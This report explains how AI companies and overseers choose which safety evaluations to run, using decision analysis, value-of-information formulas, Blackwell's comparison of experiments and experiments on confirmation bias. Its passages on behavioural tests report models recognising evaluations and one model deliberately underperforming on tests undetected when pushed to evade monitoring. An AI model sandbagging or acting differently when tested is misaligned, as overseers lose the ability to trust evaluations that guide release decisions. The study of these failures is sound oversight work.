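# How overseers choose which AI safety evaluations to run, and why they choose poorly

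## Who chooses safety evaluations and what the choice decides

An AI safety evaluation is a test whose result informs a decision about whether and how a company may train, use or release an AI model. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when pushed, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. Safeguard evaluations measure whether a model's protections hold against people trying to misuse it. Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody steers it closely. The practice is recent, and Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, dates the first version of its safety policy to September 2023.

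Nobody can run every test that might reveal a danger, because there are few specialists, some trials take months, and the next model is usually a few weeks away. Overseers therefore have to choose. An overseer may be a company's safety team or its leadership, a government institute, a regulator, or an outside evaluator. This report examines which tests they should run and which they actually run.

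Few studies have directly examined how AI overseers choose evaluations. The claim that they choose poorly rests mostly on combining experiments in which other people chose between sources of information with the public record of which tests AI companies and governments ran. This inference could be wrong. A safety team with statisticians on staff may not make the mistakes that volunteers make in a laboratory, or it may make them for different reasons.

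### The decision behind the test

Inside a company, a few senior people make the decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends protections, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. Outsiders mostly take part by invitation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that these assessments began in November 2026 with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports a similar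 arrangement at his company. Government institutes also test some models, and some laws require testing.

The overseer can usually release the model with standard protections, release it with stronger ones, or hold it back. Anthropic chose a compromise in September 2026 and released one model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5.1 generally, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and gave Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it had vetted. This decision rested on a judgment that the model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes that judgment as somewhat uncertain.

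OpenAI went through most of these options with GPT-6 Astra in under four weeks. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the top level in its framework (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported a two-week pause in part of the company's training and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the early test results and a security incident involving the company Hugging Face. After more tests, the company believed by 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Two days later it released Astra with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, which OpenAI's *Safety overview*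 (2026) describes.

Companies also hold models back for longer. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### How far to trust a flag

Errors complicate this, because a test can miss a real problem or flag one that isn't there. In an invented medical example, a clinic screens 1,000 people for a disease that 20 of them have. The prior, which is the probability given to a state of the world before the test, is therefore 2 per cent for each person. The test flags 90 per cent of the ill people (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of the healthy people (its false-alarm rate), so it flags 18 ill people and 49 healthy ones. A person with a flag has an 18 in 67 chance of being ill, or about 27 per cent.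 A person without one has a 2 in 933 chance, or about 0.2 per cent.

Now take the same test to a hospital ward where 400 of 1,000 patients have the disease. It flags 360 ill patients and 30 healthy ones, and a flag now means a 92 per cent chance of illness. But 40 of the 610 patients without a flag are ill as well, which is between 6 and 7 per cent. The test has not changed at all, yet a flag has become far more convincing and a clean result far less reassuring. In general, with prior *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*:

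probability of illness after a flag = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *s* equals *f*, the expression simplifies to *p*, so a test that flags the ill and the healthy equally often doesn't change the doctor's estimate of how likely the patient is to be ill.

The AI equivalent of being ill is being dangerous, which in practice usually means being past a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company or a rule requires stronger protections. If an evaluation misses a dangerous model, the model may go on general release with weak protections. A false alarm can delay a release or lead to safeguards that turn away legitimate users. Anthropic, for example, set Fable 5.1's filters with a wide margin, knowing they would block some harmless requests.

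The analogy is imperfect because a clinic can check its test against patients whose condition it later learns, whereas nobody has a thousand AI models of known dangerousness. Overseers must therefore estimate sensitivity and false-alarm rate largely by judgment. The prior also changes as models improve. A clean result was enough for a weak model, as in the first clinic, but testing a model close to the threshold is more like testing on the ward. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

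OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which was 27 per cent in the clinic and 92 per cent on the ward. A safety test's precision therefore depends on which models the company tests.

### The kinds of evaluation and how each goes wrong

Companies rarely publish what a test costs, so the times and costs below are rough orderings.

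| Kind | What evaluators do | Time and cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Score the model on a fixed set of questions | Hours; cheap once someone has built it | False alarms, because knowing answers is not the same as giving useful help; inflated scores if the questions leaked into training |
| Agent tasks | Give the model tools and a long job, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw | Days to weeks; hard tasks are expensive to build | Misses, if the set-up fails to draw out full ability |
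| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists probe for dangerous help or ways round restrictions | Weeks; specialists' pay | Misses whatever the specialists did not think of; results vary with the tester |
| Uplift trial | Compare people doing a task with and without the model | Months; usually the most expensive | Differences between participants hide the effect |
| Behavioural tests | Stage situations and watch for deception, sabotage or overstepping | Days once automated | Misses, if the model recognises the test |
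| Safeguard tests | Attack the filters and monitoring around the model | Days if automated, months for a public bounty | Misses attacks that nobody tried |

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates tests of whether a model can produce a given output from tests of whether that output would help someone who means harm. Many false alarms come from outputs that pass the first test but would fail the second. A model may give a correct laboratory protocol that anyone could find online, and its benchmark score would not reflect that. An uplift trial comes closer to measuring real help, but it is still a proxy, because participants only plan an attack on paper. CSET cites a January 2024 RAND study in which participants' own expertise was more likely to affect their planning than access to a language model was. That trial is too old to be good evidence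 of what current models add, but differences in expertise between participants will add noise to newer trials too. Averaging out that noise requires recruiting more people, which takes more months and more money.

Agent tasks become saturated when models score so high that the tasks no longer distinguish between them. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment on trends, some information from Anthropic and mistakes it had watched the model make. To set a limit by testing alone, METR would have had to build more hard tasks first.

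Behavioural tests can become less sensitive when a model is aware of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, signals inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The 43 per cent figure comes from an AI judge, which makes errors of its own. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The complaint seems fair, since without such an estimate a reader cannot tell how much sensitivity the audit has lost. Capability tests can fail in a related way. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring,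 though this is not evidence that it does so unprompted.

The cost of safeguard tests has started to fall. Anthropic has long paid outsiders to find ways around its filters, and it ran such bounties on its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026. It then compared the results with those of an automated attack system. The goal was for the system to match or beat all the bounty participants combined, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as complete.

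### From a threat to a list of tests

Three company frameworks are now the most influential. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. OpenAI's version 2 is the oldest, from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise it.

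Each company starts from a threat model, an account of how a model could bring about severe harm. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself), and an area must meet five criteria to get on the list. One is that evaluators can measure the ability in question. Dangers that fail go into a second category for further research. This is sensible, but it means that the list depends partly on which dangers somebody has a workable test for. Anthropic also takes ease of testing into account. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now it tests only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". A better reason, which Anthropic also has, is that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats quickly.

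The next step is to set the threshold. For biology, OpenAI's "High" level means that a model can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known threat. No one can test that directly, so evaluators use proxy tasks. OpenAI's tasks cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to its release, with questions on matters such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The company relies mostly on what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests with a warning score fixed in advance. It runs them on every model within the framework's scope before release. If the scores stay below the warning level, the Safety Advisory Group may stop there. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The automated tests therefore need to be highly sensitive, because if they miss a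 dangerous capability, the group may not look further.

Google adds an explicit safety margin by setting "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is too fast for that margin, the company can test more often or move the alert. Such margins are hard to size. An earlier Anthropic policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, but in October 2024 the company acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

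Deadlines also affect which tests are run and how well. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Releases have since come faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September 2026, three weeks after the system card for Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access. It ran a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

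Anthropic no longer names in advance the tests that will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, because it says the field moves too fast. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues its case from whatever evidence it has. The company concedes that with this approach, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

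The threshold for automated AI research shows how much room this leaves. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if it observes AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to do so. In a filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged, with stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 itself fell short. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning line.

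## How decision analysis values a test

Anthropic and METR were both unsure how close recent models had come to automating AI research, and either could have asked for another test. Decision analysis, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to value such a test before anyone runs it. The overseer first works out what they would do without the result and the average loss from that choice. They then work out what they would do after each possible result and average the losses from those choices. The difference between the two averages is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from seeing the result first.

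### Blackwell, Raiffa and Schlaifer, and Howard

The theory began with Blackwell (1951), who set prices aside and asked in *Comparison of Experiments* when one experiment is better than another, whatever the statistician wants it for. He took his definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, who called experiment α more informative than β if, in every decision problem, a statistician using α can match any expected loss attainable with β.

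Blackwell showed that α is more informative than β if someone could reproduce β's results by randomly scrambling α's, without any further look at the truth. β is then a degraded copy of α. He also proved the converse, that if α is more informative, its results can be scrambled to reproduce β's, when there are only two possible states of the world, such as "dangerous" and "safe". Sherman and Stein extended the proof to any experiment with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953) removed that limit.

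This ordering ranks some experiments but doesn't show what any of them is worth. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces measures of that worth to three later works. Schlaifer (1959) measured the expected gain in money from learning an uncertain fact before choosing. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) measured the expected gain in utility, which can give a large loss more weight than its size in money. Howard (1967) used the buying price, the most a person should pay to learn the fact. All three give the same ranking for someone who judges options only by their average cost. The rankings can differ when the chooser is averse to risk, and in that case the paper advises against using expected utility gain to compare information across different decisions.

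### The formulas

Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, set out the standard formulas, which they credit to Raiffa and Schlaifer. Let *d* be an action, *θ* the unknown state of the world and *L*(*d*, *θ*) the loss from taking that action in that state. E means an average weighted by probability, and min means the lowest value that any available action gives. The expected value of perfect information is:

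EVPI = min over *d* of E[*L*(*d*, *θ*)] − E[min over *d* of *L*(*d*, *θ*)]

In the term before the minus sign, the overseer has to pick one action and live with it in every state. In the term after it, they learn the state and then pick. A real test gives only a result *y*, which is evidence about the state, so the expected value of sample information is:

EVSI = min over *d* of E[*L*(*d*, *θ*)] − E over *y* of { min over *d* of E[*L*(*d*, *θ*) | *y*] }

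No real test can be worth more than knowing the truth, so the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any test. Jackson and colleagues also define a partial version, the value of learning one unknown exactly while the others stay uncertain. They used it to find which gaps in the data contributed most to the uncertainty in estimates of HIV prevalence. Health economists have used such methods for years, according to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*.

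If the same action is best for every possible result *y*, the overseer will take that action whatever the test shows. The action's expected loss, averaged over all the results, equals its expected loss before the test. The two terms of EVSI are therefore equal, and the test is worth nothing, however accurate it is. The value of a test, before counting its cost, is never negative, because the overseer can always ignore the result.

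People who write about AI evaluation make the same point without the algebra. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that an evaluation's value ultimately depends on whether its findings influence deployment decisions and the safeguards around them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), which deals mostly with cybersecurity tests, starts the design of a test from the decision it is meant to inform. A test that is "worth nothing" in this sense is worth nothing only for the decision being analyzed. Its result might still help researchers understand why a model is dangerous, or help somebody else decide.

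### An example worked in full

An overseer has to choose between standard and stronger protections for a new model. The costs are invented, in arbitrary units.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard protections | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger protections | 10 | 10 |

Stronger protections remove the harm but always cause a loss of 10 through delay, engineering work and refusals of harmless requests. If the model is dangerous with probability *p*, the average loss under standard protections is 100*p*. The overseer should therefore choose stronger protections whenever *p* is above 0.10.

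Two tests are available. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, so it rarely misses a dangerous model but flags many safe ones. Test B has a sensitivity of 0.50 and no false alarms, so it misses half the dangerous models, but every model it flags is dangerous.

If the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 0.20, the expected loss is 20 with standard protections and 10 with stronger ones, so without a test the overseer chooses the stronger ones. With perfect information, the overseer would use stronger protections only when the model is dangerous, which lowers the expected loss to 0.20 × 10 = 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8.

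| Prior 0.20 | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag | 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.51 | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Chance of danger after a flag | 0.19 / 0.51 = 37% | 100% |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 0.01 / 0.49 = 2% | 0.10 / 0.90 = 11% |
| Best action after a flag | Stronger | Stronger |
| Best action after a clean result | Standard | Stronger |
| Expected cost with the test | 0.51 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 6.1 | 10 |
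| Value of the test | 3.9 | 0 |

B is worthless here because a clean result still leaves an 11 per cent chance of danger, just above the 10 per cent at which the overseer would relax.

Suppose the prior is lower, at 0.05, perhaps because the model is only a small step beyond one already in safe use. Without a test, standard protections cost 5 on average and stronger ones cost 10, so the overseer chooses standard protections. Perfect information would reduce the average cost to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it is worth 4.5.

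| Prior 0.05 | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag | 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.4275 | 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 |
| Chance of danger after a flag | 0.0475 / 0.4275 = 11% | 100% |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 0.0025 / 0.5725 = 0.4% | 0.025 / 0.975 = 2.6% |
| Best action after a flag | Stronger | Stronger |
| Best action after a clean result | Standard | Standard |
| Expected cost with the test | 4.275 + 0.25 = 4.525 | 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 |
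| Value of the test | 0.475 | 2.25 |

The ranking has reversed, although neither test has changed. At a prior of 0.20, the overseer would have protected the model anyway, so a test helps only by clearing models that don't need protection. A clears 49 per cent of cases and saves 10 on each, for a gain of 4.9, but loses 1 on the few dangerous models it misses, leaving 3.9. At a prior of 0.05, the overseer would have released the model with standard protections, so a test helps only by finding danger. B finds half the dangerous models and saves 90 on each, for a gain of 0.025 × 90 = 2.25. A finds nearly all of them and saves 4.275, but loses 3.8 to false alarms, leaving 0.475.

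A test's accuracy, the share of models it classifies correctly, is a poor guide to its value. At a prior of 0.20, B classifies 90 per cent of models correctly and A only 67 per cent, but only A is worth running.

A small change in the assumptions would give test B a value above zero. If stronger protections left 20 units of harm from a dangerous model instead of none, B would be worth 1 at the prior of 0.20, and A would still be worth more, at 4.1. The figures in the first table also depend on whose losses they count, and a company that bears only part of the harm would enter different ones.

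### When one test beats another for every decision

A is better at one prior and B at another, so neither is better overall. Blackwell's 1951 paper gives an exact rule for comparing pass/fail tests when there are two states of the world. The rule uses the beliefs that each test's results would produce starting from even odds. One test is at least as good as another for every decision if its flag raises the belief at least as high and its clean result lowers it at least as far. If one test's flag raises the belief higher but the other's clean result lowers it further, the ranking depends on the decision.

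If the chance of danger starts at 50 per cent, a flag from test A raises it to 70 per cent and a clean result lowers it to 8 per cent. A flag from test B raises it to 100 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to 33 per cent. The rule doesn't rank either test above the other, because a flag from B raises the chance more but a clean result from A lowers it more.

A third test, C, has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. It raises fewer false alarms than A and misses fewer dangerous models than B, so a committee might choose it as a compromise. But its two beliefs, 67 and 36 per cent, lie inside the ranges of both A and B, so C is never better than either test, for any prior and any losses. Even if an overseer ran A and ignored 37 per cent of its flags at random, A would still match C's sensitivity of 0.60 and have a lower false-alarm rate, 0.25.

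Such clear cases are uncommon, and they become rarer as the question grows more detailed. Blackwell gave an example with three possible states instead of two, in which an arbitrarily small change to the error rates destroys the ranking. Danger from AI comes in several kinds and many degrees, so most pairs of real safety evaluations are probably unranked, as A and B are. Blackwell also proved that when a ranking does exist, it still holds after the statistician adds the same experiment to both sides, provided the added experiment is independent of the original two, and overlapping tests don't meet that condition.

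### Why a little testing can be worth nothing

Suppose the developers of Test B gradually raise its sensitivity while keeping its false-alarm rate at zero. At the prior of 0.20, the test has no value until its sensitivity passes 0.56, because below that a clean result still leaves the chance of danger above 10 per cent. Above 0.56, the value is 18*s* − 10, where *s* is the sensitivity. The value is therefore 0.8 at a sensitivity of 0.60, 4.4 at 0.80, and the full 8 for a perfect test.

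Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under fairly mild conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If more information is worth anything, its value must therefore at some stage rise faster than its quantity. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why the first small amount adds nothing in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When a person has a limited number of actions, each one is best over a range of beliefs. A weak signal shifts the person's belief slightly within that range, so they do what they were going to do anyway.

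The same thing happens when evaluators repeat a weak test, such as one with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. At the same prior of 0.20, one clean result lowers the chance of danger to 14 per cent. Two lower it to exactly 10 per cent, where the overseer is indifferent, so two runs are still worth nothing. Three runs are worth 0.58, because three clean results justify standard protections. A fourth run adds nothing, five runs are worth 1.13 and ten are worth 2.07. These figures assume that the runs err independently. Repeated runs on one model tend to share blind spots, in which case even ten clean results might not be enough to justify standard protections.

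*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) lists some consequences of this nonconcavity. People will not buy small quantities of information, and a slight change in its price can take them from buying none to buying a lot. They will also tend to specialise. This is a reason for an overseer with a limited budget not to spread quick checks thinly over every possible danger, since those checks may not change any decision.

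The theorem has exceptions. One is when the decision maker is exactly indifferent, because any evidence can then change the decision. Another is when evidence is rare but conclusive. Chade and Schlee give an example in which a signal seldom appears but settles the question when it does, so even a tiny amount of information can change the decision. Test B works this way at the prior of 0.05, where its value is 4.5 times its sensitivity. Even a version that detected only one in a hundred dangerous models would be worth 0.045, because the overseer would release the model unless the test flagged it. A few hours of probing by a clever attacker can therefore be worthwhile before a release that everybody expects to go ahead, but the same probing achieves nothing if the overseer already plans to add stronger protections.

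Whitmeyer also shows that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. If the overseer can choose the most useful test of any given size, even a small amount of information has positive value, and each addition is worth no more than the one before. If an adversary picks the least useful test of that size, small amounts are almost always worthless. So a small budget can still help if the overseer chooses a test for its effect on the decision. At a prior of 0.20, the small test worth having is one that seldom clears a model but is never wrong when it does. The nearest practical equivalent may be to check an easy step that any attack would require, since a model that truly cannot do the step cannot carry out the attack. The check would have to be very careful, because a model may fail only because it was prompted poorly.

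How much a clean result means also depends on how far past the threshold a dangerous model would be. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a model of this. They place danger on a single scale, and they assume that tests for abilities the AI system lacks always come back negative. False alarms are therefore impossible, as with Test B. If the threshold is at *y** and the system's true level is *y*, the chance of detecting the crossing is:

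1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y** to *y*

Here *r* measures how well the tests cover each level of danger. If *r* is 0.5 throughout, the chance of detection is 78 per cent for a system three units past the threshold, 39 per cent for a system one unit past it, and close to zero for a system just past it. A clean result is therefore least reassuring about a model that has only just crossed the threshold, which is the case overseers most want to catch early. Bova and colleagues recommend building some tests close to the current frontier and others for more severe dangers. They accept that estimating *r* for real tests will usually be hard.

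### What a test costs, and which to run next

A test is worth running only if its value exceeds what the overseer gives up to run it. Jackson and colleagues call the difference, EVSI minus the cost of collecting the data, the expected net benefit of sampling. Test A is worth 3.9 at the prior of 0.20, so an overseer should decline it if fees and losses from delay would total 5. The value of perfect information provides a quick first screen. It is 8 at that prior, so an overseer can reject a trial that costs 9 without estimating its error rates.

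Tests can also do harm. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) expresses the value of an evaluation as expected information gain, minus expected ethical harm, minus expected cost. It divides the ethical harm into parts, such as lost privacy or unfairness, and weights each one. One of its examples is Tesla's testing of self-driving cars on public roads in California, which drew criticism after crashes. The paper offers the formula as a prompt for reflection and doesn't suggest that its terms are easy to estimate.

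Some safety evaluations are too dangerous to run in full, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that ethics or cost may rule out running an evaluation from end to end. Evaluators then use proxy tasks, as OpenAI does for biological weapons. A proxy avoids the harm but usually has higher error rates, and so a lower value of information. Ethics therefore affects the calculation twice, through the harm of the full trial and the usually lower accuracy of the proxy. An overseer who subtracts the harm but assumes the proxy is as accurate as the full trial will tend to overestimate the proxy's value.

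Costs also make the order of tests matter. Suppose A and B err independently and the prior is 0.20. B alone is worth nothing. But if the overseer runs A first and gets a clean result, the chance of danger falls to 2 per cent and the plan switches to standard protections. B could now change that plan, so having it available after a clean result adds 0.45 to the value of the programme, for a total of 4.35. Repeating A would be useless, because even a flag would raise the chance of danger only to about 5 per cent. If A flags the model instead, the chance of danger rises to 37 per cent. A clean result from B would lower it only to 23 per cent, so the test worth having is a fresh one with A's error rates.

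Running B first and then A whenever B comes back clean also gives 4.35. But that order requires the second test 90 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when A goes first, so A should go first if the two tests cost about the same. Blackwell's ranking shows when such planning is unnecessary. In one sampling problem, a statistician draws repeatedly from any of four groups, one of which is more informative than the rest. Drawing from that group every time beats any plan that adapts to the results so far.

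People seem to understand some of this without being taught it. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, had 156 students guess whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of its 100 balls matched the jar's colour. Each student got four free draws and could buy up to five more. A student who had seen all four free draws, three of them red, needed at least three more draws to change the guess. A student who had seen two red draws, with two free ones still to come, had the same belief about the jar, but a single purchased draw could change the guess when combined with the free ones. As the theory predicts, students whose draws favoured one colour this strongly bought more when free draws were still to come. A safety team may likewise be right to run a weak test early if it knows that a better one will follow.

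### When nobody agrees on the numbers

Valuing a test this way requires a prior and a table of losses, and for AI catastrophe there is no agreement on either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports expert views ranging from Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, to Yann LeCun, who thinks it effectively zero. An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 per cent.

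Newer estimates depend heavily on how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if progress is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. A tenth of humanity is roughly 16 million times as many people as 50, so the losses are even more uncertain than the probabilities.

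*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that historical data are sparse or absent for rare and severe harms, and that how to properly use expert judgment instead remains underexplored. It also warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to put on the same scale as deaths or financial losses.

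Part of this disagreement doesn't affect the choice of test. An overseer needs the probability that a particular model has passed a particular threshold, not the probability that AI destroys civilisation this century, and the previous model's record helps in estimating that narrower probability. The remaining uncertainty is still large, so it makes sense to vary the numbers and see which rankings hold. The next table shows the results for A and B, with the cost of stronger protections kept at 10. "Loss" is the harm from releasing a dangerous model with standard protections, and values are rounded to two decimal places.

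| Prior | Loss 100 | Loss 1,000 | Loss 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | A 0, B 0.05 | A 0, B 0.50 | A 5.49, B 5.00 |
| 0.01 | A 0, B 0.45 | A 5.45, B 4.95 | A 0.95, B 0 |
| 0.05 | A 0.48, B 2.25 | A 3.23, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| 0.20 | A 3.90, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

The pattern runs along the diagonals because the choice depends almost entirely on the prior multiplied by the loss, which is the expected harm of releasing with standard protections. When that product is below about 4, only B has value. Between about 4 and 20 both tests have value, with B worth more below 9 and A worth more above it. From about 20 to somewhere between 100 and 120, only A is worth running. Above that range, neither test is worth running, and the overseer should apply the stronger protections without testing. Two people whose priors differ tenfold would choose the same test if their estimates of the loss differ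 tenfold in the opposite direction. They only need to agree roughly on how the expected harm compares with the cost of protection.

If the sceptics' 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's 20 per cent were priors about a single model, the two groups would not choose the same test at any loss in the table. At a loss of 100, the sceptics would want B and the concerned group A. At 10,000, the sceptics would want A, and the concerned group would want the stronger protections without testing first. Perfect information would still be worth 8 to the concerned group, so they could still benefit from testing, but they would need far more sensitive tests. Even at a prior of 0.05, with a loss of 10,000 and A's false-alarm rate, a test is worth running only if it misses no more than about one dangerous model in a hundred.

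The tests' error rates are also uncertain, and an overseer can handle them the same way. At the original loss of 100 and a prior of 0.20, test A has some value as long as its sensitivity is above 0.73, but that value falls from 3.9 at a sensitivity of 0.95 to 1.2 at 0.80. At the prior of 0.05, test B would still beat A comfortably even if it flagged 5 per cent of safe models. An overseer unsure of A's sensitivity should therefore worry about it most when planning to relax protections after a clean result.

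An overseer who doesn't want to name a single prior can consider a range and prepare for the worst case in it, an approach Whitmeyer also analyses. With priors from 0.05 to 0.20, the worst case in the example is always 0.20, so A saves 3.9 and B saves nothing. The method gives a definite answer, but it lets whoever holds the highest prior make the decision.

Blackwell rankings need none of these numbers. Li and Zhou (2015) proved, in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, that the rankings also hold for people who dislike not knowing the odds, provided they commit in advance to how they will act on each result. A committee that cannot agree whether the danger is one in a thousand or one in five can still agree to drop Test C. It can also drop any test if no possible result would change any member's choice.

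## Preferring tests that confirm what is already believed

Most pairs of real safety evaluations have no Blackwell ranking, so which one is better to run depends on what the overseer already believes. Psychologists have long suspected that people in this position choose the source most likely to confirm their beliefs. Experiments partly support this, but they also show that the confirming source is sometimes the right choice.

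### Two advisers with opposite biases

*How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment with 344 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each round, a participant saw an urn of 20 green and orange balls on a screen and guessed the colour of one ball that the computer drew at random. The more common colour made up 70, 75 or 80 per cent of the balls, which gave the participant a prior belief about the draw. Before guessing, the participant chose one of two computerised advisers to report on the ball. The screen showed how likely each adviser was to give each report, depending on the ball's colour.

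In twelve rounds, the two advisers leaned in opposite directions. In six of these, they could report falsely. The green-leaning adviser reported every green ball correctly but also reported green for 30 per cent of orange balls, and the orange-leaning adviser did the reverse. In the other six, the advisers never gave a false report but could stay silent. The green-leaning adviser revealed 70 per cent of green balls and 30 per cent of orange ones, and the orange-leaning adviser did the reverse. Two more rounds, in which both advisers leaned towards orange, checked that people understood the task. One adviser recognised 70 per cent of green balls and the other only 30 per cent, so the first plainly dominated the second.

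Participants earned $10 if their guess in one randomly chosen round was correct. They also got $5 for turning up and smaller sums for stating accurate beliefs, filling in a survey and doing well on a reasoning test. On average they earned $21.50. They got no feedback between rounds.

This design rules out two common explanations of confirmation bias. Participants had no reason to want the ball to be green, because the prior kept changing, and they did not have to wonder which adviser to trust, because the screen showed the error rates.

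### Why the better adviser changes sides

Suppose 70 per cent of the balls are green. Without an adviser, a participant should guess green and will be right 70 per cent of the time.

When advisers can report falsely, a participant who follows the green-leaning adviser guesses wrong only if the ball is orange and the adviser reports green. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the guess is right 91 per cent of the time. A participant who follows the orange-leaning adviser guesses wrong if the ball is green and the adviser reports orange. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the guess is right 79 per cent of the time. The advisers are equally error-prone, but the green-leaning one makes its errors on orange balls, which are less common.

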